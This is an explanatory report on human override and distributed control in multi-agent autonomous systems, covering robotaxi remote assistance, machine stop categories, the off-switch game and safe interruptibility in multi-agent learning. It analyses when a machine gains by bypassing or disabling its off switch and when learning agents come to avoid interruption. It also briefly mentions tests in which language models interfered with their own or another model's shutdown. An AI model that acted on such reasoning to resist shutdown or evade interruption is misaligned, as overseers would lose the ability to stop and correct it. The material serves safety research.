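# Human override and distributed control in multi-agent autonomous systems

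## What human override and distributed control mean

A multi-agent autonomous system is a group of machines or programs, called agents, that sense their surroundings, choose their own actions and share a task or a space. Examples include a city's driverless taxis, drone swarms, warehouse robots, the controllers of a power grid and teams of software agents. Designers must decide whether one decision-maker directs all the agents or each agent decides for itself, and whether a human can overrule their decisions. Some argue that such systems should keep a human off switch and spread decisions among the agents. Critics respond that a single AI coordinating everything would be more efficient and safer.

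### Who decides in a fleet of driverless cars

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026. They gave more than 400,000 rides a week, with about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. The software in each car does the driving. When a scene is ambiguous, the software sends a request to an assistant, who replies with advice that it can use or reject.

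The company makes other decisions, such as when a car goes into service and which trips it takes. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, separates the two kinds of decision. Its "dynamic driving task" consists of steering, braking and responding to other road users, and excludes scheduling trips and choosing destinations.

Waymo's remote assistants cannot brake its driverless cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that give first responders access to a manual override in the vehicle. The rules also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars. Companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave.

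Under central control, one decision-maker chooses the actions of all the agents, either by sending each agent a command or by changing the environment in which the agents move (*Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025). Under distributed control, each agent chooses its own actions using its own sensors and messages from other agents. *Holonic Graceful Transitions Across Centralized, Decentralized, Distributed, and Local Control* (2026) expresses this for a power grid as the set of information available to each controller. The controller at point k of the grid has its own measurements Y_k(t), its own earlier commands U_k(t), and a short message M_j(t) from each active neighbour j, but not the state of the whole grid.

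*FireGround* (2026), a benchmark for robot teams in house fires, compares central and distributed control. In the central version, one program keeps a memory for the whole team. Whenever any robot finishes an action, the program can send every robot either "continue" or a new action, and a new action cancels whatever the robot was doing. In the distributed version, each robot has its own decision-making program and memory, and the robots broadcast messages labeled urgent, important or useful. An urgent message makes the receiving robot replan, while important and useful messages wait until its next decision.

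A robotaxi fleet is under hybrid control, in which a coordinator sets goals or plans and the agents make some decisions themselves, such as how to avoid a collision. The coordinator can be a program, a machine or a person.

Usage varies a good deal between fields. Many robotics papers use "decentralised" for what this report calls distributed control, while the grid paper's title distinguishes the two. Agents under distributed control can still coordinate. Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, describe a warehouse where each robot heads for a parcel without regard to the others, so two robots sometimes go for the same one. If each robot broadcasts which parcel it intends to fetch, the robots can divide the work without a central planner.

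### Kinds of override

An override is a human command that takes precedence over what an autonomous system would otherwise do. A human can stop one agent or all of them, and an override that only stops agents is an off switch. A human can also veto an action the system proposes, redirect the system to another goal or place, or operate the machine directly.

In early 2026 several driverless-vehicle companies told the US senator Edward Markey what their remote staff can do, and their answers differ more than the shared phrase "remote assistance" suggests. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at the trucking company Aurora can only give information or advice. At May Mobility, staff can approve manoeuvres that the car proposes outside its normal repertoire, so withholding approval presumably works as a veto, but they cannot steer or brake. Tesla gives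 its staff the most control. Karen Steakley wrote in the company's letter to the senator that they can change a car's destination and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. The car's own software must also grant them access, so even this override depends on the software it overrides.

Advice that a car may reject is not an override. The distinction may be less clear in practice, because a car that follows bad advice has in effect obeyed a command. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office reported that a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

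The supervisor is the human who watches the agents and can override them. Waymo's remote assistants are not supervisors, because they only advise the cars and do not watch them continuously. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, sorts human roles by what the machine can do alone. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot proceed until the human makes a decision. With a human "on the loop", it runs by itself and the human can alter what it does. This second role has three forms: the human watches live and intervenes at once, reviews the system's actions afterwards and changes only what comes later, or sets limits before the system starts. An emergency off switch needs somebody watching live, or at least an alarm that summons somebody quickly.

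A temporary override of an agent that learns from experience is called an interruption. The agent follows an imposed behaviour for a while and then goes back to choosing for itself.

### Why the two choices are separate, and why they conflict

Whether a human can override a system is one question and where its decisions sit is another. Every combination is possible.

| Who decides | A human can override | No human can override |
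|---|---|---|
| Central control | One program routes every warehouse robot, and a supervisor has a stop button | The same program without the button |
| Distributed control | Drones avoid one another by their own sensors, and each accepts a radio command to land | The same drones beyond radio range |
| Hybrid control | A company assigns trips, cars drive themselves, and first responders have a manual override | Delivery robots that receive a route in the morning and have no link afterwards |

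Distributing control makes human override harder. If agents act only on a single coordinator's commands, a person can stop them all by halting the coordinator. Under distributed control, the stop command has to reach each agent, and some may be out of contact.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich rate how easily a human can be brought into the system as high under central control and low under both distributed and hybrid control. They argue that a supervisor can deal with one decision-maker but can hardly follow, in real time, behaviour that arises from many local interactions. Under distributed control, people can still set limits beforehand and review the system afterwards. The ratings are qualitative summaries of other people's studies, not measurements.

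But the coordinator is also a single point of failure, a part whose failure stops the whole system. If it breaks, the supervisor may lose both the plan and the stop button. A designer can put a separate stop button on every machine, but then somebody has to get to each machine to press it. A designer can instead give a distributed fleet a fleet-wide stop command, but this adds a part that all the agents share, and a false alarm or an intruder could trigger it and halt every machine.

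### Stopped is not the same as safe

A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm. Stopping does not always produce one. A drone that cuts its motors falls, a power station that disconnects leaves a gap in the supply, and a driverless car that halts in front of a fire engine blocks its way. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reported penalties for cars that stand in the way for more than 30 minutes. The law firm Covington notes in its summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), that companies must also tell first responders how to remove a car from the road.

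Makers of industrial machines have had to deal with a version of this problem for a long time. The international standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets out for the company's robot arms:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once. Engineers call this an uncontrolled stop, since nothing steers the machine as it comes to rest.
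- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts it.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on.

Cutting the power is the simplest stop and depends on the fewest working parts. It is not always the gentlest or quickest, because a heavy wheel without power or a brake coasts, and an electromagnet without power drops its load. Category 1 avoids these problems but relies on the controls for a few moments longer, which makes it a poor choice if the controls have failed. Category 2 lets the machine hold its position and resume, but the machine stays powered next to whoever pressed the button.

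Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains that the stop categories a machine needs depend on an assessment of its risks. The designer therefore decides in advance what the emergency button does, and the person who presses it cannot choose a different kind of stop. Control Design's trade article *How machines stop in emergency situations*, which covers the same categories in an American standard, assigns emergency stops to category 1, the controlled version.

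For driverless cars, the nearest equivalent is the "minimal risk condition". SAE International defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At levels 4 and 5, the two highest levels of automation in SAE's standard, the car has to reach this condition without human help. The condition varies with the car and the place. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault stopping on the hard shoulder of a motorway and a slow city shuttle with a damaged laser sensor stopping immediately.

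The difficult case is a car that stops in a live traffic lane. SAE International's definition can count this as a minimal risk condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objected that if the term covers whatever state a car can manage at the time, every car always achieves it, and the term means almost nothing. The proposed remedy was to split the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best stop that the driving system can manage, given its own faults. The "expected" condition is the best stop that the road and the rest of the vehicle allow. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both conditions are a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the software may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. The attainable condition is then a stop in the lane, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so the driving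 system has failed.

A second gap lies between a low risk of crashing and a low risk of harm. SAE International's wording covers only crashes. The British definition, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), covers a collision "or other loss", which could include the delayed fire engine. A safe state in the full sense must have a low risk of both crashes and other harm.

### The arguments as premises

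The case for a human off switch rests on four premises.

- H1. Autonomous systems meet situations that nobody designed for.
- H2. A human notices when this happens.
- H3. The human's stop arrives in time.
- H4. Stopping is safer than going on.

The switch helps in a particular emergency only if all four premises hold in that emergency. H1 has support from both people who build such systems and people who distrust them. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) estimates that safety-critical systems need a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one failure in 11,000 years of continuous running, and thinks AI components alone cannot guarantee it.

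H2 requires a person who is watching, or an alarm that still works when the rest of the system is failing. H3 depends partly on distance. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay between car and assistant as 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 30 mph, a car travels about two metres in the shorter time and a little over three in the longer. The human is slower than the connection, and the car travels another 13 metres for every second a person spends working out what is happening. H4 involves all the questions about safe states, and whether it holds can change from one street to the next.

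The case for distributing decisions has four premises as well.

- D1. Separate deciders fail independently.
- D2. Local information is fresher than information that has travelled to a centre and back.
- D3. The loss of coordination is small.
- D4. One faulty decider does limited damage.

D1 is a claim about probability. If each of ten agents has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail that day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If all ten run the same program, and a fault in it stops every copy on 1 per cent of days, the chance is at least 1 per cent. In a common-cause failure like this one, many agents fail at once because they share a part, a program or a condition, so agents that decide separately do not necessarily fail independently.

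D4 concerns how far one failure spreads, not how many agents fail. A car with a bad map may block one junction, but a coordinator with a bad map can send the whole fleet there. *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* describes robustness to agent failure as an intrinsic property of distributed and local control, and *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) likewise associates decentralised systems with resilience. D3 is the drawback of distributed control. It has little effect on the warehouse robots that announce their parcels, but their task is easy to divide.

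The case for one central AI has three premises.

- C1. A full view of the system gives better plans.
- C2. One decision-maker avoids conflicts between agents.
- C3. One decision-maker is easier to test and to stop.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich defend all three for drone swarms and similar systems in dangerous missions, though with a human in command of the central node. A central node can weigh every task against every vehicle, whereas vehicles deciding separately may each choose the task that suits them and make the overall mission less successful. It can also send a consistent new plan to all the vehicles. Engineers can make its decisions reproducible, so that the same inputs give the same outputs, which helps them test the system beforehand and find the cause of an accident afterwards.

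They address the worry about a single point of failure with a backup command node that takes over automatically, a network with several paths for each message, and some freedom for each vehicle to decide within broad orders. That freedom is already a step towards hybrid control. Their abstract concludes that central control with such backups outperforms the alternatives on every measure, but their comparison table gives it only a medium mark for fault tolerance and for robust communication, even with the backups, and gives distributed and hybrid control a high mark for both.

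C1 and C2 directly contradict D3, since a large gain from central planning means a large loss from giving it up. The second half of C3 favours the off switch, so somebody who wants one central AI can consistently want an off switch on it. A more radical critic would leave the switch out, arguing that the AI judges danger better than the human who would use it. That critic has to deny H4, at least for the moments when the human would use the switch. The off switch and distributed control may also conflict, because the more widely a system spreads its decisions, the harder it may be for one human to notice that something is wrong (H2) and to stop every agent in time (H3).

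## The off-switch game, a model of a machine that lets itself be stopped

All four premises for a human off switch assume that the machine obeys. A machine that pursues a goal may have a reason to disobey, because it cannot reach the goal once somebody switches it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This reason arises even if nobody programmed the machine to preserve itself.

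Researchers call the task of designing around this the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a leading formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the task is to design agents that shut down when somebody presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Without the last requirement the problem would be trivial, since a machine that does nothing is easy to switch off. Under the formal definition in *Human Control* (2023), a system has shut down only if any subagents have shut down too, which matters for a coordinator that has set other machines to work.

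### Three choices

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot's aim is to get the best outcome for the human, and it moves first. It has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. The outcome is worth U.
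- It can switch itself off. The outcome is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. The robot gets U if it acts without waiting and 0 if it switches itself off, so neither choice can do better than waiting. In symbols, E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0), where E is the average over the robot's probabilities for U.

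Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The difference of 4 is the average harm that the human prevents.

Even slight uncertainty makes waiting better for the robot than acting. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting yields 9.8 and waiting yields 9.9. The advantage disappears only when the robot is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make machines suitably uncertain about their objectives, so that the machines can learn from a press of the switch. If lightning triggered the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from the press and would have no reason to leave the switch working.

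### A human who makes mistakes

If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. Acting yields 2, so waiting is better only when e is below 0.4. If the human decides by tossing a coin, e is 0.5 and waiting yields 1.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. When the possible gain and loss are equally large, the robot benefits from waiting only if the human errs less often than the robot's best guess would. For a robot that is 99 per cent sure, waiting helps only if the human errs less than 1 per cent of the time. This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. But people want an off switch largely to stop robots that are confident and mistaken, and those robots make the same calculation.

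Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that this human allows the action is π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a more erratic human. With β = 5, the human errs about 12 per cent of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, and about 45 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. If the robot's probabilities for U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

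Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) measures how steeply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot generally has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain or the human's judgement is better, and less reason when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad. The paper's example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

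A designer could try to make the robot obedient by making it more uncertain about the user's wishes than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that such a robot has a stronger incentive to wait but is less useful, because it ignores some of what it knows about those wishes. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the bell curve and the particular pattern of human error. They proved that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's probability of deciding correctly in each of the two cases. (The theorem as printed has a slip in its last term, which the proof corrects.)

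Their result separates two errors that e combines. If the human wrongly stops a good action with probability f and misses a bad one with probability m, waiting in the worked example yields 6 − 6f − 4m. A supervisor who never touches the switch has f = 0 and m = 1, so waiting yields 2, the same as acting, and the supervisor neither helps nor harms. This holds only if the machine treats silence as permission. If it does nothing until somebody answers, silence yields 0.

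### One supervisor and many machines

The game has one robot and one human. To extend it, suppose one supervisor watches n robots, each robot faces the decision in the worked example, and the supervisor's error rate is 0.01 × n, up to 0.5. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Machines watched | Error rate | Value of waiting, per machine | Gain over acting, all machines |
|---|---|---|---|
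| 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 30 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 40 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 | −50 |

The supervisor's total contribution is greatest with 20 machines. At 40 the supervisor adds nothing, and beyond that each machine has a reason to bypass the switch. Two supervisors with 20 machines each would produce a gain of 80. The real relation between workload and error may not be linear, but overload has happened, as when driverless cars waited for human confirmation during a San Francisco power cut.

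If a central coordinator submits one plan for all 40 machines, the supervisor makes only one decision. With an error rate of 0.01, waiting then yields 5.9 per machine, or 156 more than acting across all 40. This assumes that a plan for 40 machines is as easy to judge as one machine's action, which is doubtful. Central control also means that if the supervisor misses one error, all 40 machines take the bad action together.

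### A robot that learns what the human wants

In the original game, the robot's probabilities for U are given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled where they come from. The human first sends a message listing their choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses the list to estimate the human's tastes. It then compares a new option with the status quo and decides whether to implement it, do nothing or defer to the human.

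The human has limited rationality and sometimes picks the worse of two options, especially when they are close in value. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to such a human. Whether a robot with some uncertainty defers depends on how much it has learned and how erratic the human is. With a fully rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives.

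They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 imperfect choices. A robot that computed only a single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred, while robots that also computed their uncertainty sometimes did. The researchers take this as a reason not to build such systems on models that ignore uncertainty. The result follows almost directly from the set-up, since a robot with no doubts has nothing to learn by deferring. It is useful in practice as a warning, because standard neural networks often produce only a single estimate.

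Benavoli and colleagues object that Wängberg and colleagues treat an irrational human as someone who tries to get the worst outcome. That assumption is odd, but it does not affect the arithmetic, because someone who chooses wrongly between two options necessarily picks the worse one. Their stronger objection is that the robot in the 2017 model never learns what the human prefers.

### What the human cannot see

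Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In their example, an assistant program has some code for deleting a user's files. The code works on either the old or the new version of the operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the user knows which version the computer has. The four combinations are equally likely:

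| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best by allowing the code on the new system and stopping it on the old one, which yields 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to 7/4. So the assistant does better by sometimes acting without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational.

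Giving the user more information does not always fix this, and in some versions of the game it makes the assistant defer less. But if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the user without loss. A supervisor of many machines rarely has such complete information, because each machine's sensors pick up far more than the supervisor can follow.

### When a machine should shut down

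In all these models the robot obeys because its own calculation favours obedience, so an error in the calculation can remove the reason to obey. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which a programmer's mistake about human values has this effect. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a robot might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn what people prefer. Carey recommends looking for systems that obey as long as one small, verified module works, even if the rest is wrong. Similarly, an emergency stop that cuts a robot arm's power works even if the arm's control software is faulty.

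In a follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task. If the robot merely lost 100 points for disobeying, a task worth 101 would outweigh the penalty, and any other finite penalty could be outweighed in the same way. Under strict priority, the robot first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and uses the value of the task only to break ties. In tests, some language models have interfered with their own shutdown or another model's.

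A drawback of strict priority is that a car that always obeys will also obey the toddler. Thorstad's definition allows such exceptions because different behaviour may be desirable in different situations. It requires agents to shut down on request "in circumstances C" and not to try to prevent requests in those circumstances. Thorstad focuses on circumstances where the agent's actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

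For that case, Thorstad argues that researchers have not shown shutdown to be as difficult as they often suppose. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers to stay on will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad replies that the proof concerns an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be bad, as in the off-switch game. This reply works only if the agent cares about what people want and reads the request correctly, and Carey and Neth question these conditions.

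In a fleet of robots, the reliability of an override depends largely on who decides whether circumstances C hold. A designer can settle some cases in advance, for example by making a vehicle ignore a passenger's stop button in a tunnel. If the machine decides at the time, the override again depends on the machine's judgement, which may be what has failed.

### What the game leaves out

The game describes a veto more closely than an emergency stop, because the robot asks before it acts, and acting without asking counts as bypassing the human. Most driverless cars do not ask before each manoeuvre, but a first responder may still be able to stop them. The game is also played only once, so it leaves out what a robot learns from being stopped, which matters for self-driving cars that learn from interruptions.

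The original game also leaves out delay. Waiting carries no penalty in the game, but a car that proposed to brake for a pedestrian and waited for an answer would hit the pedestrian. The signalling-game paper comes closest to representing this, by subtracting a penalty for each message. If the penalty is 1 in the worked example, waiting yields 5 − 10e, and the human's error rate e must be below 0.3 for waiting to be the better choice. With any such penalty, a robot that is certain never asks, even if the human is perfectly rational.

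The game sets the value of being off at 0, so it does not separately represent the harm a stop can do. Suppose stopping does 4 units of harm, perhaps because the car blocks a fire engine. With a perfect human, waiting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4, which is still better than acting. But because mistaken stops now do harm, waiting yields 4.4 − 10.8e at error rate e, and the highest tolerable error rate falls from 0.4 to about 0.22. If stopping does more than 10 units of harm, a rational human never presses the switch. Garber and colleagues' version can represent such cases because it gives being off its own value in each situation.

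For a fleet, the off-switch game's largest omission is other agents. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the game to two robots that can each ask for supervision. When each robot's best action does not depend on the other's, both become more willing to ask as the human becomes more rational. The paper then considers robots that are unsure whether their interests conflict, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the best move depends on the opponent's. In part of the range calculated, a robot became less willing to accept supervision as the human became more rational. The paper covers only a few small games, and it identifies conditions under which both robots defer even when their interests may conflict. Still, a designer who has tested the off switch on one robot cannot assume that two will respond the same way.

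The game supports the off switch only under certain conditions. It assumes H1 and H3, since the robot is uncertain from the start and the human's answer always arrives in time. The robot then has a reason to obey if the human usually recognises a bad action (H2) and stopping is better than that action (H4). Private information and overload both weaken H2. They also count against distributed control, because fresh local information (D2) can give a machine a reason to act without asking. A coordinator asks the human a single question, which gives some support to C3, the claim that one decision-maker is easier to stop, but a wrong answer then causes the widespread damage described in D4.

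## Two self-driving cars that learn from each other's interruptions

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, many real machines keep learning after a human stops them. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring the most reward over time. Human interruptions change the rewards the machine collects, so it may learn to avoid the situations in which humans interrupt it.

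*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes how human override could go wrong with two self-driving cars. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind, on a road too narrow for overtaking. Each car earns reward for reaching its destination quickly and loses some for getting too close to the car in front. Without interruptions, the cars learn to drive fast and far apart.

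Adam, however, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob never touches his controls. Bob's car learns to tailgate because it collects more reward when Adam does not brake. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he does not dare to brake, because he can no longer do so safely even though his brake still works.

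Suppose, for illustration, that Bob's car earns 10 points a minute at full speed and 4 while Adam brakes, and loses 2 for following too closely. If Adam brakes a fraction p of the time when he has room, keeping a safe distance earns 10 − 6p and tailgating earns 8. Tailgating earns more once p exceeds one third, so the more cautious Adam is, the more likely he is to lose the use of his brake. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that a malicious Adam could brake in a pattern chosen to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit.

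### One robot and one supervisor

Orseau and Armstrong had already studied the problem for a single robot in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their robot works in a warehouse, where it gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside brings an average reward of only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

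They proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. An interruption has three parts, written ⟨I, θ, π^INT⟩. I determines when an interruption begins, for example when somebody presses a button. π^INT is the behaviour that the human imposes, such as braking. θ is the probability that the robot switches to that behaviour when the interruption is triggered. It starts below 1, because a robot that people always stop at the same spot never finds out what else it could do there, and then rises towards 1.

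A robot is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns the behaviour that would be best with no further interruptions. Such a robot neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

Whether a robot has this property depends on its learning rule. In Q-learning, a widely used rule, the robot keeps a table of Q-values. The entry Q(x, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation x. After each step, the robot receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation y, and updates the entry:

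new Q(x, a) = (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [r + γ max Q(y, a′)]

Here α sets how fast the robot learns, γ sets the weight given to future rewards, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in y. Suppose the old entry is 5, the reward is 1, the best next action is worth 6, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The new entry is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 6) = 5.14.

If a human now forces the robot to take a next action worth only 2, the result is still 5.14, because Q-learning uses the value of the best available action whether or not the robot takes it. Another rule, called Sarsa, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, so its new entry is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 2) = 4.78. Sarsa therefore lowers the value of going where humans step in, and the robot learns to stay away. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They fixed Sarsa by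 making it update on an action the robot would have chosen itself.

### Why two safe learners are not a safe pair

The maximum in the Q-learning formula keeps a car's own interruptions from affecting what it learns, but not those of the car in front. It therefore does not help Bob's car, which nobody interrupts. When Adam brakes, Bob's car receives a smaller reward r and a slower next situation y, and it learns from these as ordinary road conditions.

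The single-agent definition also stops making sense here because it compares what a robot learns with the best possible behaviour. The best way for Bob's car to drive depends on how Adam's car drives, which is changing too. Several agents learning together often fail to settle even into a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore defined *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which concerns each step of learning and not the final result. It requires two things.

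- **Exploration never ends.** For some θ that rises towards 1, the agents still try every joint action in every state infinitely often. A joint action is the list of what all the agents do at one moment.
- **Updates are independent of interruptions.** For every agent i among the m agents, P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ = Q | Q⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, Q⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ = Q | Q⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, Q⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The equation means that, given all the agents' current tables, the state sₜ and the action aₜ, the probability of interruption does not affect what agent i learns from the step.

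This is weaker than the single-agent definition. Interruptions can still push the agents into some states more often than others. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that if the agents could settle into several stable patterns, interruptions may tip them towards a particular one.

### The matching game

A small game shows which learners meet the definition. Agents a and b each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. The game has only one state, and γ is 0, so a Q-value estimates just the immediate reward.

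Suppose first that each agent sees what the other did. Agent a then keeps four Q-values, one for each pair of choices. When both agents choose 0, the reward is 1 whether b chose freely or a human forced it, so the interruption doesn't change the value a learns for that pair. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that such agents, called joint action learners, always satisfy the definition if exploration continues and the learning rule is "neutral". A neutral rule never uses θ itself, and the data it learns from depend on θ only through the agents' current tables, the state and the joint action. Q-learning is neutral and ordinary Sarsa is not. The drawback is that the tables can become very large. With ten agents and five actions each, each agent's table needs 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, entries for every state.

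Now suppose each agent sees only its own choice, as an independent learner does, so agent a keeps just two Q-values. Humans force a to choose 0 and b to choose 1, each with probability θ. Agent b currently prefers 1, but with probability ε it explores by choosing at random. It therefore chooses 0 only if nobody interrupts it, it explores, and the random choice is 0. This happens with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ), which is also the probability that a earns a reward after choosing 0.

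With ε = 0.2, that probability is 0.10 without interruptions and 0.01 when θ is 0.9. If a's Q-value for choosing 0 is 0.5 and α is 0.1, the value rises to 0.55 after a match and falls to 0.45 after a mismatch. How often it rises depends on θ. This dependence violates the definition, which completes the proof.

In this version, interruptions only strengthen a belief that agent a would have formed anyway. They do more damage if agent b prefers 0, because the probability of a match is then (1 − ε/2)(1 − θ).

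| Interruption probability θ | Match after a chooses 0, if b prefers 1 | Match after a chooses 0, if b prefers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The last column shows that, as long as b's preference stays the same, agent a learns to choose 0 if nobody interrupts b and 1 if people interrupt b often. If the interruptions then end, b goes back to choosing 0 while a still chooses 1, so their choices don't match. Like Bob's car, a has adapted to the humans who control another machine.

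### One signal for the whole system

The remedy is to signal to every agent, at the end of each step, whether anyone interrupted any of them. If so, they all discard that step. In the matching game, b then chooses 0 in 10 per cent of the remaining steps if it prefers 1, and in 90 per cent if it prefers 0, whatever the value of θ. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that independent learners with a neutral rule and lasting exploration satisfy the definition when they have this signal. Bob's car would discard every step in which Adam braked, so those interruptions would no longer lead it to tailgate.

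Distributed learners that cannot see one another's actions therefore need one piece of system-wide information before people can safely interrupt them. Adam's car could broadcast it, so no central controller is needed. But all the agents then rely on the same message, and when it is lost, they keep interrupted steps in their data. If humans interrupt each of two agents half the time, and the signal misses one interrupted step in ten, about 23 per cent of the steps that the agents keep are interrupted ones.

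The signal also wastes data in a large fleet. If humans interrupt each car in one step out of a thousand, independently of the others, 100 cars keep about 90 per cent of their steps and 1,000 cars keep 37 per cent. A fleet of 3,000, about the size of Waymo's, would keep 5 per cent. A designer could limit the signal to nearby cars. That is probably good enough where distant cars do not affect one another, but the proof does not cover that case.

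Discarding data can itself mislead a learner, as Orseau and Armstrong warned. Suppose a car takes 100 fast bends and skids on ten of them, and the passenger brakes at every skid. If the car discards the data from those ten bends, it learns from the other 90 that fast bends are safe. The proof avoids this by assuming that whether an interruption occurs depends on the situation and the actions, not on how the step turns out. In a real car, the software would have to keep the data from the start of the skid and discard only what came after the passenger braked.

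### The price of endless exploration

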